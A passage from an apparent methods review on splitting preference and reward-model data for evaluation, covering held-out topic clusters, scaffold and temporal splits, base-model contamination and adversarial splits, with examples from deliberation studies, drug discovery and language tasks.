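The held-out topics were probably not far from the training topics. To select them, the team drew 1,000 random selections of topic clusters and kept the one in which the average distance between clusters was most similar in the held-out and training sets. This makes the held-out topics about as varied as the rest, but doesn't make them any more different from the training topics. With more than a hundred topics of about 25 questions each, most held-out topics were probably closely related to one in training, as smoking is to food taxes. The experiment therefore mainly tests new issues that involve familiar considerations.

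The topics were not new to the underlying language model either. The team built its reward model on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that it had also used to generate the questions from 152 hand-written examples. Chinchilla's original training text must have covered every topic well enough for the model to write questions about it. That text would also have covered the railways, which newspapers have discussed for decades, but not an issue that arose after the model was trained.

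The new topics were also less contested, with participants disagreeing about the proposal in 37.1% of rounds, compared with 50.6% on known topics. Part of this difference is probably due to group size. The figures apparently come from the comparison with other language models, in which groups had five members for known topics and four for new ones, and smaller groups are more likely to be unanimous. If people's views were independent, going from five members to four would by itself lower the figure from 50.6% to between 43% and 47%.

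The remaining difference did not necessarily make it easier for the system to beat human opinions. On known topics, its best statement beat the best human opinion 66% of the time when the group was divided and 63% of the time when it was not. Applying these rates to the mix of divided and undivided groups on new topics lowers the expected win rate by only 0.4 points, so the mix explains little of the 5.5-point drop. The mix could matter more for the reward model, because choosing a statement for people who already agree requires less knowledge of how they differ.

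Bakker's team recruited new participants for every session. This avoided one possible leak, because the reward model had no earlier ratings from the people whose reactions it predicted.

#### The follow-up study

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the system into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They expanded 175 hand-written questions into about 5,500 generated ones. They sorted questions into 105 clusters, again with the Universal Sentence Encoder and k-means, and kept 12 topics out of training. The new reward model learned from participants' rankings of statements and still took each person's opinion as input.

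The main evaluation included held-out topics and covered 1,047 rounds of deliberation by three sets of participants, who could criticize a first statement before the system revised it. All three sets preferred the revised statement, by 64% to 68%. This is good evidence that the criticism was useful, but it doesn't separately measure the reward model's accuracy on new topics.

In the study's most realistic test, new people used the system to discuss known topics. Tessler and colleagues held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They chose its nine questions from topics that participants in the training data had rated as important, such as immigration and the minimum wage.

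### Close neighbours in different clusters

Even when clusters are kept whole, a test question can closely resemble a training question, because two similar questions can fall in different clusters. Chemists have documented this problem in drug discovery, where they often use a scaffold split to test models that predict which molecules will have a desired effect. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same core structure in either the training set or the test set.

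Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2024) point out in *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* that two different cores can be almost identical. Benzene and pyridine, for example, are six-atom rings that differ at only one position. They were the two most common cores among the molecules that the US National Cancer Institute had tested on one line of cancer cells. A scaffold split can put all the molecules with a benzene core in the training set and all those with a pyridine core in the test set. A model can then predict the effect of many test molecules from near-copies in the training set.

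Guo and colleagues compared the scaffold split with one based on overall similarity, using 33,118 molecules and 60 cancer cell lines. They compressed each molecule's description with UMAP, a technique that keeps similar items close together, and grouped the molecules into seven large clusters. Their main measure was the hit rate, the share of molecules predicted to be active that really were. In one test on a single cell line, two simple models had hit rates of about 80% with the scaffold split and 0% with the UMAP clusters. A neural network pretrained on 20 million molecules reached 11.9% on the UMAP clusters.

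The hit rate exaggerates such changes if a model labels only a few molecules as active. But the model with the highest median hit rate across all 60 cell lines also depended on the split. It was a random forest with scaffold splits and the neural network with UMAP clusters. A laboratory that relied on scaffold splits would have picked the model that did worse on unfamiliar molecules.

Bakker's team held out topics in a way that resembles a scaffold split, forming many small clusters and randomly assigning each to the training or held-out set. Some of these clusters have equally uncertain boundaries. The vaccination cluster contains "Should the government be responsible for public health?", which would fit just as well with smoking. The cluster on food taxes contains "Should we remove all tax on food and groceries?", which has more to do with the cost of living than with health. If a developer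 held out vaccination and trained on smoking, views about the state's role in health would appear in both sets.

#### Checking the separation

Imperfect groups can still remove part of the inflation. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) compared several splits with a chronological split of data from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis. On average, scores on scaffold splits were closer to those on the chronological split than scores on random splits were. There was also some evidence that the chronological split was harder than the scaffold split, so the scaffold split may have left some of the inflation in place.

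In other cases, grouping barely separates the data. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, calculated the average similarity between training and test molecules for eight datasets. In three of them, neither scaffold splits nor UMAP clusters made the two sets significantly less similar than random splits did. Scaffold splits separated the data least where few molecules shared a core, because assigning groups of one or two molecules at random is almost the same as assigning single molecules. A developer who sorted questions into too many clusters would have the same problem.

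Reimer and colleagues also report that scores on scaffold splits differed significantly from those on random splits in only 5 of 34 combinations of model and dataset. The count was the same for UMAP clusters. All the significant differences involved the same neural network. The lack of significant results for the simpler models is weak evidence that the splits made no difference, because their scores varied a lot from one split to the next and the researchers applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. For example, one random forest's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59 on UMAP clusters, and the drop was not statistically significant.

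They recommend measuring the similarity between the training and test sets directly, which is good advice, but an average over all pairs can miss the leaks that matter. Suppose a test question has an exact copy among 1,000 training questions and a similarity of 0.1 to the other 999. The average similarity is only 0.101. In one of the three datasets where the average similarity had not changed significantly, holding out UMAP clusters lowered the neural network's AUC from 0.92 to 0.77.

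Similarity to the nearest training question is a better check. The developer can rank the test questions by this measure, read the 50 closest pairs, and merge any two clusters that cover the same issue. The whole procedure is also worth repeating with other starting points and other values of k. If accuracy on held-out clusters ranges from 58% to 70% depending on these choices, a single figure of 64% would be misleading.

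Large differences between the training and test sets don't guarantee a harder test either. Larson and Shah used another method to split a set of short texts, and a classifier could tell the training texts from the test texts almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). Accuracy on the actual task did not fall, however. The two sets differed in average length (7 versus 15 words), and the model handled short and long texts about equally well. Clusters of value questions could also form around length or style, so someone should read a sample from each cluster before holding it out.

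#### Considerations that cross topics

Careful reading will not remove every connection between training and held-out issues, since considerations such as paternalism matter on many topics. Holding out gambling while training on food taxes and smoking is the right test for a health ministry planning rules on alcohol, but the ministry with the railway question needs a harder one.

The developer can make the test harder by merging clusters into families of related issues and holding out a whole family at a time. If 125 clusters became 15 families, each family would be better separated from the rest, but the accuracy estimate would have much wider error bars. Reporting both scores would show how much the model depends on training on related issues. If accuracy is 68% on held-out clusters and 57% on held-out families, much of the model's success on new issues probably comes from considerations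 it learned from related ones.

### The same people on both sides

Holding out clusters of issues can leave the same people in both the training and test data, so a model that receives information about the person can use that person's answers on other issues. If someone opposed every ban in the training data, the model can predict that they will oppose a ban on fireworks without having learned anything general about bans. A model without this information may still learn the tastes of a small pool of annotators, such as a preference for long answers.

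Whether this is a leak depends on the intended use. A ministry that regularly consults the same panel will have earlier answers from its members, so the test should include those answers. If the ministry wants to predict how the wider public will react, the developer should hold out people as well as issues.

Suppose the developer holds out a fifth of the issues and a fifth of the people, and each person has judged every issue the same number of times. The table shows how this divides the comparisons, and the accuracies in it are invented.

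| | Known issues | New issues |
|---|---|---|
| **People in training** | 64% of comparisons; accuracy 80% | 16% of comparisons; accuracy 65% |
| **New people** | 16% of comparisons; accuracy 77% | 4% of comparisons; accuracy 62% |

The developer trains only on the 64% in the first cell, minus a small sample kept for testing, and then tests on the other three cells to find what causes the drop. In this example, performance falls 15 points on new issues and 3 points on new people, so collecting judgments on more issues would probably help more than recruiting more people.

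This design removes more than a third of the training data and leaves few comparisons in the cell with both new people and new issues, only 400 from a dataset of 10,000. Rotating the held-out groups puts every comparison in that cell once, but with five groups of issues and five of people, it requires 25 training runs. A developer who can do only one run should at least report the four cells separately, since their average would depend mainly on how many people and issues were held out.

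## Training on the past and testing on later questions

Most users want a preference model to predict judgments that people have not made yet. A developer can imitate this with a temporal split, training on older judgments and testing on newer ones. If a dataset covers 2023 to 2025, the developer might train on the first two years and test on the third. The developer does not have to define an issue or choose an embedding or a number of clusters, and the test set contains the mix of questions people asked in 2025. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on testing language systems and lists chronological splits among the remedies for tests that do not match the intended use.

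The developer needs to know when people gave each judgment. In chemistry, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes temporal splits as the gold standard but notes that most public benchmarks lack the dates needed to make them.

### Why accuracy falls on later data

Accuracy can fall on later data for several reasons. The later questions may concern new issues, or people may have changed their minds about old ones, for example after a steep rise in train fares. The developer may also have changed how the data was collected, such as by rewording the questions, hiring a different labeling company, or using a newer language model to write the candidate statements.

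To separate the effect of new issues from the other causes, the developer can also hold out some issues from the earlier years and measure accuracy in four cells. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Judged before the split date | Judged after the split date |
|---|---|---|
| **Known issues** | 80% | 76% |
| **New issues** | 66% | 60% |

If 30% of the later comparisons concern new issues, the temporal split gives a score of 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 60% = 71.2%, 8.8 points below the 80% from a random split. Accuracy on known issues fell by 4 points, which would have happened even without new issues. The other 4.8 points are lost because later accuracy is 16 points lower on new issues than on known ones (0.3 × 16 = 4.8). Retraining on recent judgments might recover the 4 points, but recovering the other 4.8 would require judgments on more issues.

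The bottom row should contain the same issues in both columns, or the comparison across time will mix easy issues with hard ones. An issue that first arose in 2025 has no earlier accuracy for comparison, so it needs a separate score. The top right cell matters by itself in some uses, such as estimating survey answers for a year when nobody asked the question.

#### Changed opinions or changed data collection

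The 4-point drop on known issues could still come from changed opinions or from changes in the wording, statements or raters. To separate these causes, the developer can have the original raters repeat some of the old comparisons in 2025, with the old wording. If accuracy on the repeats is 79%, changed opinions explain about 1 point of the drop, and the other changes explain the remaining 3.

Inconsistent answers lower accuracy in both periods, so they do not cause a drop. They do make a small drop hard to measure, because each changed answer makes a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. If 6–20% of answers change, as Keswani and colleagues found for kidney patients, the developer would need between 2,300 and 7,700 repeated comparisons to measure the change in accuracy to within 1 point, even if the comparisons were independent. Asking some questions twice in the same week would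 also help distinguish inconsistency from real changes of opinion. If 15% of answers change within a week and 22% within a year, the extra 7 points are a sign of real changes.

Keswani's team also tested whether models become outdated when only the people can change. They trained a model on each participant's choices in one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. One group of 153 participants gave unstable answers and changed how they weighed the patients' features. In three of four tests, the error rate for this group rose significantly as the number of questions since training increased. The researchers drew the patients' features at random from the same ranges in every session, so new issues cannot explain the increase.

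Even then, it was unclear which changes a model should follow. Some participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important, perhaps because they were working out what they believed or because they were getting tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes of belief and ignore the effects of fatigue, but that choices alone cannot distinguish them. The study also lasted only about two weeks, so it provides little evidence about how opinions change over years.

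### When later questions repeat old issues

A temporal split can also be too easy if few of the later comparisons concern new issues. Suppose that only 5% do, and that accuracy on known issues remains 80% because opinions and data collection stay the same. A model that did no better than chance on the new issues would still score 78.5%, and the developer would probably conclude that it handles new questions well.

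Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots, contain some of this repetition. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Including near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95) raised the figure to 9%. Different questions on the same issue would usually fall below that cut-off, so the share of issues that return must be higher, but we can't tell from these figures whether most issues do.

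Over longer periods, the prompts on the site changed. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while the share in English fell from over 80% to nearly half. A temporal test on such data can therefore contain copies of old prompts and also measure a change in who visits the site.

Deleting later questions that closely resemble a training question would leave a score for unfamiliar questions only. It is better to keep them and report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions separately, as with any mixture of known and new issues.

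### Which split predicts later performance

Drug companies have the best evidence on this question because they keep dated records and eventually test the molecules whose effects they predicted. Sheridan (2013) compared three ways of choosing test molecules with true prospective prediction, in which the model predicts results that do not exist yet. Selection by time gave the closest R² to prospective prediction. Random selection gave an R² that was too high, and a version of leave-class-out selection, which holds out whole classes of similar molecules, gave one that was too low.

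As expected, the temporal split resembled prospective prediction, since both test a model on later molecules. The more useful result is that one of the other two methods overestimated performance and the other underestimated it. If preference data behave the same way, a random split will overestimate how well a model handles next year's questions, and a split by issue will underestimate it.

One explanation, from *SIMPD* (2023), is that chemists design new molecules using what they learned from earlier ones, so later molecules are related to the old ones but not copies of them. Political questions may develop similarly, since a tax on sugar can lead to proposals for a tax on salt. In 138 datasets from the drug company Novartis, random splits usually gave higher scores than temporal splits, and neighbour splits, which test on the molecules with the fewest close relatives, usually gave lower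 ones. In some datasets, however, both scores were higher than the temporal score. A developer whose data has no dates could report scores from a random split and a split by issue as a rough range, but later accuracy might still fall below it.

In *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*, Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026) set aside the later molecules in 15 datasets from Merck. They then split the earlier molecules in 15 different ways to see which split best predicted the model's rank correlation on the later ones. Holding out whole k-means clusters overestimated this correlation by a median of 0.02, compared with 0.22 for the worst method. But in 7 of the 15 datasets, the cluster-based estimate was off by more than 0.10, and the paper's statistical test did not clearly distinguish the method from random splits.

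This result is more favourable to cluster splits than Sheridan's. The discrepancy may depend on how much the held-out groups differ from the rest of the data, since Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira used only ten clusters, which they consider very coarse for the largest datasets.

#### Separating time from novelty

In *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, Almendra and Falcao (2026) ran a version of the four-cell test on public data covering 43,573 molecules and 14 proteins. They classified each molecule as active or inactive. They tested models on random molecules and on molecules from later years, each time with and without those that closely resembled a training molecule. Their measure is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

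| | Random test molecules | Molecules from later years |
|---|---|---|
| **All test molecules** | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| **Close relatives of training molecules removed** | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Removing the same number of test molecules at random left the score at 0.73, so the smaller test set did not cause the drop to 0.48. Almendra and Falcao conclude that later molecules are harder to predict for reasons beyond the lack of close relatives.

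This is probably right, but the table doesn't fully separate time from novelty. Only 14% of the random test molecules had no close relative in training, compared with 91% of the later ones. The later molecules also had a typical similarity of 0.29 to the nearest training molecule, compared with 0.47 for the random molecules that remained after filtering. Some of the fall from 0.48 to 0.19 may therefore come from greater novelty. A developer who fills in the same table for preference data should check that the new issues in both columns are about equally distant from the training issues.

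The later scores may also be unusually low because the data come from many research groups. According to *SIMPD*, public data of this kind lack the continuity of a single company's project.

### Drift in language

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) studied the same problem in news classification, emoji prediction for tweets and headline writing. It compared models' scores on the latest text, which was held out from training, with their scores on random splits of the earlier text. The news classifier made 68% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but 62% fewer on headlines from the final year. The emoji model made 12.5% fewer on random splits and 9.1% fewer on tweets from a single later day. Headline-writing scores were also lower on the later text. The comparison did not separate new subjects from changes in how people write.

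Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, have since measured the effect of time more directly. They trained small language models on web text from single years and tested each one on text from every other year. Because text from some years is harder to predict, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year. The remaining loss grew with the number of years between the training and test text, and it grew faster when the test text came later.

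They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets. The most recent year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. Using it instead of the average over all earlier years reduced the prediction error by about a third. Later questions were not always harder. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on recent scientific citations but better on recent news questions.

None of these datasets records people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about preference models. They do suggest that developers should report accuracy for each year instead of pooling it. They also show how a change in data collection can look like a change in the world. The sharpest yearly shift in subject matter came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive that supplied the text, began to cover many more websites.

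### What the base model has already read

An issue that is missing from the preference data can still appear in the text used to train the base model (the language model the developer starts from), as with the topics that Bakker's team held out. That text may include opinion polls on the railways as well as articles about them.

Blocking cannot remove this knowledge, because a split only determines which comparisons the developer uses to adjust a base model that has already learned from its own training text. To remove the knowledge, the developer would have to train another base model without any text on railways, which would require finding all of that text and would be extremely expensive for a large model. A small experiment may be feasible. Thomas and colleagues trained 411-million-parameter models on single years of text, and a developer could build preference models on two such base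 models, one trained on text from before an issue arose and one on text from after. But small models may make less use of their training text than large ones do.

A simpler check is to have the base model choose between the statements before any preference training. If it is right on 64% of comparisons on held-out issues, and the preference model is right on 66%, the preference data added only 2 percentage points. The check doesn't show whether the base model memorized a poll or inferred what people would prefer.

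#### Evidence that exposure raises scores

Forecasting tests suggest that exposure to test material during training can greatly affect measured accuracy. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were between 5 and 26 points more accurate on questions about events whose outcome was known before the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends, than on later questions. The earlier questions may also have been easier, so exposure may not explain the whole gap. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models whose training text included known amounts of test material. Measured accuracy rose with every increase in the amount.

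These results concern facts with a recorded outcome. Training on text about a political debate is weaker exposure than training on the answer to a test question, so the effect on preference models could be much smaller.

Exposure is difficult to measure just by comparing scores before and after the training cut-off. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a success rate of 74.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on periods it might have read about and 72.8% on later ones. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that exposure was harmless, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

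Another problem with comparing older and newer models on the same questions is that there may be no model old enough. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examines 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, no model's training text ended before the benchmark's release. Where older models do exist, they are often weaker, so a lower score doesn't mean that exposure to the questions helped the newer ones.

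### Questions written after the training cut-off

Developers can limit exposure by testing on questions that people wrote and answered after the base model's training cut-off. If the issue itself is older than the cut-off, the model may still have seen discussion of it in training.

| Test question | What the base model may have read |
|---|---|
| Written and answered before the training cut-off | The question, people's answers and the public debate |
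| Written and answered later, on an older issue | The public debate and earlier polls |
| Written and answered later, on an issue that arose later | Debate on related issues |

A question written today about the railways belongs in the middle row. The model cannot have memorized answers to it, but may have memorized how people answered a similar poll five years ago. Newly collected prompts, like those in RewardBench 2, have the same limitation if they concern old subjects. Only the questions in the last row test the model on issues new to both the preference data and the base model. Such issues are rare soon after the cut-off, and the model has still been trained on text about the considerations behind them, such as cost and fairness.

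The table also assumes that the cut-off date is correct. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* points out that a stated date does not show which documents were used in training. Later stages of training can add newer text, including the preference data, so the developer has to check those dates too. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* allows a safety margin by using only questions settled at least 30 days after the documented date. *SoundnessBench* (2026) restricts its claims to models with documented cut-offs, and says that this reduces the risk of contamination but does not eliminate it.

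Information can also become public before its official release. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) identified papers released after the models' cut-offs, then checked for earlier mentions of the results in talks, abstracts and news reports. The models reported no memory of results from the 39 papers that passed this screening, but they recalled results from some of the excluded papers. A developer of preference data should similarly check whether a ministry or polling company published early results.

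### Leakage or legitimate knowledge

If the base model has read the test comparisons and people's recorded choices, that is clearly leakage. Its score then partly measures memory, and it can't have memorized choices that people have yet to make. It is less clear whether knowledge of the public debate should count as leakage.

The argument for allowing this exposure is that the transport ministry will use the same base model, including everything it learned about railways in training. If that knowledge helps the model predict what people want, a test that removed it would understate how well the model will work for the ministry. Human experts on public opinion also read newspapers and old polls, and nobody considers this cheating. Exposure does not bias the score if the base model's training data will contain as much about future issues as it does about the test issues, for the same reason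 that a random split is valid for familiar questions.

The argument against allowing it is that this condition often fails. Researchers tend to test on issues that people have argued about for years, such as smoking bans, because they can easily write questions and find opinions about them. The base model has seen no such debate about an issue that arose last month, so its accuracy could be much lower. Its knowledge may also be out of date. A model that learned from old articles that voters oppose public ownership could do well on old judgments and badly on new ones.

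Exposure also affects what a good score means. Suppose a developer claims that a model trained on people's judgments about food taxes and smoking learned principles that also apply to railways. If the model recalled a railway poll, its correct prediction would be useful but would not be evidence for the claim. Dhar and colleagues note that memorization is hard to distinguish from generalization when companies don't disclose their training text.

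Both views are therefore reasonable for different purposes. A user who needs accurate predictions can accept that the base model's training data covered the debate, as long as the test issues have been discussed in public about as much as the issues the model will be used on. For the railway question, long-debated issues held out of the preference data make a fair test, preferably with judgments collected after the training cut-off. For a question about a technology nobody had heard of last year, the developer would need to test on issues that arose after the base model's training ended.

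## Splits built to be hard

An adversarial split divides the data so that the test set is as hard, or as unlike the training set, as possible. This makes it a more demanding test than a temporal split, which uses whatever questions came later, or a cluster split, which usually picks the held-out issues at random. If a model still does well, the developer has some reason to hope that it will handle issues nobody foresaw.

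An adversarial split only moves existing comparisons between the training and test sets, so it needs no new texts or judgments. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are single inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made alterations of this kind in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite chatbot answers to be, for example, longer, vaguer or more flattering, and compared people's choices between the versions with those of preference models. The models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. Because the two versions differ mainly in one feature, such a test shows what the model is responding to, but people have to judge the new texts.

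### A region around a random centre

Finding the most dissimilar split of a large dataset exactly is infeasible, so Søgaard and colleagues approximate it:

1. Measure the Wasserstein distance between texts, using their word counts. This is the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other.
2. Store the distances in a search tree, so that a program can find any text's neighbours quickly.
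3. Choose one text at random as the centre.
4. Put its k nearest neighbours in the test set, where k is the number of test items wanted.
5. Train and validate the model on everything else, then test it.
6. Repeat from step 3 with a new centre, and average the scores. The researchers used five runs.

Suppose a developer applies this procedure to value questions with k set to 300, and the random centre is a question about cigarettes. The test set would include the other smoking questions, then perhaps questions about alcohol and gambling, until it reached 300. That cutoff can split an issue between the test and training sets, and test questions near it still have similar questions in training. The procedure also doesn't compare centres, so the average describes a typical compact region of the data, not the worst one.

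### Other ways to make a test hard

Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, maximize a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy. To measure it, they mathematically transform the features that the model computes for each item, average them separately over the training and validation sets, and take the distance between the two averages. They maximize this distance while keeping the mix of labels the same in both sets, which is equivalent to sorting the items into two clusters with a variant of k-means. They use the split to choose between models, not to estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

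Testing on rare texts also makes a split harder. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) uses the language model GPT-2 to calculate how probable each text is, then puts the least probable texts in the test set. Error rates were 93% higher than with random splits for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 33% higher for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. With preference data, this method would reserve questions with unusual wording or subjects for testing.

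Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, work with shortcuts, which are cues that usually but not always point to the right answer. They train a model only on items where the shortcut works and test it only on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The developer doesn't have to know what the shortcut is, because there are three ways to find items that go against one:

- Take the items that a model keeps getting wrong throughout its training.
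- Train a model on only part of each input, such as the second of two sentences, and take the items it finds hardest.
- Cluster the items, and take those whose label is in the minority within their cluster.

The third method produced the largest drops. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, a model trained on all the data got 73.5% of the minority items right, while a model trained without such items got 31.3%, far below chance. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 71.8%, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Models trained on the shortcut-friendly data still scored 88% on the ordinary test set, so that score alone would not have shown how much they relied on shortcuts.

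### Seven language tasks

Søgaard and colleagues tested which of several splits gives the most accurate estimate of performance on new samples, meaning texts of the same general kind from another source or a later date. Most scores in the table are the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model avoided. The last row is an error, so lower is better there.

| Task | Random splits | Adversarial splits | New samples |
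|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's embedding | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words from an embedding | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Rating translations (error) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

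Random splits overstated performance on the new samples for all seven tasks. Adversarial splits gave the closest estimates on average, with a mean squared difference of 0.011, compared with 0.030 for random splits. Holding out the longest sentences was nearly as accurate, at 0.015, and took much less work.

The average depends heavily on the two tasks that use embeddings. Without them, the mean squared difference would be nearly the same for random splits (about 0.005) and adversarial ones (about 0.004). Adversarial splits overestimated future accuracy on four of the seven tasks, though they were designed as a worst case. They underestimated it on the other three, and the emoji model did worse than its baseline. A developer therefore can't treat an adversarial score as a lower limit on future accuracy, or correct it in a known direction.

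The case against random splits is stronger than the case for adversarial ones. Removing the part-of-speech model's final layer lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930, so random splits ranked the two versions in the wrong order. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets, and using adversarial or other biased splits where that is impossible.

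### A study that favoured random splits

Liu and Dorr (2024) came to a different conclusion in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. They tested four kinds of model on morphological segmentation, the task of dividing a word into meaningful parts (such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s"), in 19 languages. For each language, they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as a new test set. They divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, either at random or with an adversarial split, and checked how well the evaluation score predicted the score on the new test set.

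The table gives the F1 scores of the most accurate model, averaged over the languages.

| How the researchers chose the new test | Split of the remaining words | Evaluation score | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarially | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Random splits predicted the score on a random new test almost perfectly. The design nearly guaranteed this, because both tests were random samples of the same word list. Wadoux's team defended random sampling for maps in this same situation. When the new test was adversarial, the adversarial split gave the better estimate. Averaged over all four models, it overestimated the score by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for random splits.

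Liu and Dorr also found that models trained on random splits usually did better on the new test, for example 0.65 against 0.59 in the last two rows. This is expected, because an adversarial split removes an unusual part of the data from training. It matters little for evaluation, since a developer can retrain on all the data after the test. Their ranking results are more relevant. The order of the four models was the same on the evaluation set and a random new test in 91.47% of cases with random splits and 90.26% with adversarial ones. On adversarial new tests, the figures were 78.67% and 75.79%. Random splits did slightly better both times.

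The two studies are compatible if the best split is the one that most resembles the intended use. Søgaard and colleagues took their new samples from other sources or later dates, so the samples differed from the training data more than a random sample would. Liu and Dorr would have preferred new data from other domains, but couldn't find any for the 19 languages. A ministry asking about a new issue is probably closer to Søgaard and colleagues' situation than to Liu and Dorr's.

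### Why a dissimilar test can be easy

Splytters, the library from Larson and Shah, lets researchers compare many of these methods on the same data. The table shows how far accuracy fell, relative to random splits, on the five text-classification tasks mentioned earlier.

| What goes into the test set | Smallest drop (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One side of a cut that separates the data where similarity is lowest | 0.0 | 36.1 |
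| Items farthest from the centre of the data | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Items with the minority label in their cluster, plus their neighbours | 10.5 | 34.1 |
| Isolated items in sparse regions | 6.6 | 20.3 |
| Whole clusters | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Items that maximize the mean discrepancy | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The same method produced both extremes in the first row. On questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, it led to the drop of 36.1 points. On sentences labeled by sentiment, it produced the split between short and long texts mentioned earlier, which was no harder than a random split because length had little to do with whether a sentence was positive or negative.

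The theory that Napoli and White use allows for this result. It gives an upper limit on the error:

validation error ≤ training error + discrepancy + λ

Here λ depends on the type of model and on how well a single ideal model could do on both sets. If the training error is 0.10, the discrepancy 0.30 and λ 0.05, the validation error can be as high as 0.45, but it can also be 0.10, so a large discrepancy allows a large error without causing one. The discrepancy is most informative when it is measured on features the model uses for the task, which is why Napoli and White measure it there. Larson and Shah used a general-purpose encoder not trained for these tasks, which may be one reason maximizing the discrepancy had so little effect.

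A test set that differs from the training set can even be easier than a random one. Godbole and Jia reversed their split, training on the rare texts and testing on the common ones. The two sets were as different as before, but one model's accuracy on sentence pairs was 96.7%, compared with 91.0% on random splits and 82.6% on the original split. The original split was hard because its test texts were rare, not simply because they differed from the training texts.

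Value questions can behave the same way. A question about hunting endangered birds might be unlike anything in a dataset on health policy, but if nearly everyone opposes the hunting, a model could easily predict the answers. Nearly identical questions can also be hard to predict, because some people answer them differently, as with banning cigarettes and banning e-cigarettes. A developer who wants a hard test should therefore check that accuracy falls, as well as measure how far apart the two sets are.

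Developers could also abuse the choice of method. On the sentiment data, one developer could report no drop and another a 29-point drop, using the same model and sentences. Even within the minority-label method, changing the number of clusters from 5 to 200 changed the drop by a median of 15.9 points across 12 text, image and audio datasets. Larson and Shah advise developers to report the random-split score alongside any other score, with the method and its settings.

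### Issues where the longer answer loses

A developer working with preference data can identify a shortcut that a model is likely to learn and design the test to detect reliance on it. Suppose a dataset has 50 issues with 200 comparisons each. People choose the longer statement 70% of the time on 40 of the issues, but only 35% of the time on the other 10, perhaps because the long statements on those issues place an unpopular proposal after several paragraphs of background.

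A model that always picks the longer statement is right on 63% of all comparisons. It would also score 63%, on average, if the developer held out 10 issues at random, because the longer statement is usually right on most issues, including new ones. A random split by issue therefore doesn't expose this shortcut. If the developer holds out the 10 issues where the longer statement is usually wrong, the model scores 35%. A second model that uses content and is right 66% of the time on every issue would beat the first by an average of only 3 points on a random split, but by 31 points on this one.

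To adapt the method to politeness, the developer can have raters or a language model score the tone of each statement, then hold out the issues on which people tended to reject the more polite statement. Another shortcut a model can learn is to predict the side that majorities usually favour. If most people in the training data support restrictions on most issues, the developer can hold out the issues where most people oppose them.

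That last test should select issues rather than individual dissenters. If the developer held out every comparison in which someone rejected the majority's choice, a model without information about the person would score worse the better it had learned the majority's view. Only a model that receives each person's opinion, like the one Bakker's team built, could pass.

Length is probably the easiest of these shortcuts to test. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests it using votes on chatbot answers, keeping only comparisons in which people rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much formatting. Five reward models scored between 20.3% and 50.7%, and four did worse than guessing. The models had been trained on other data, so this was a separate test set, not a new split of their training data. But it shows that real reward models can rely on length, and perhaps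 formatting, so heavily that they choose the answer people rejected more often than not.

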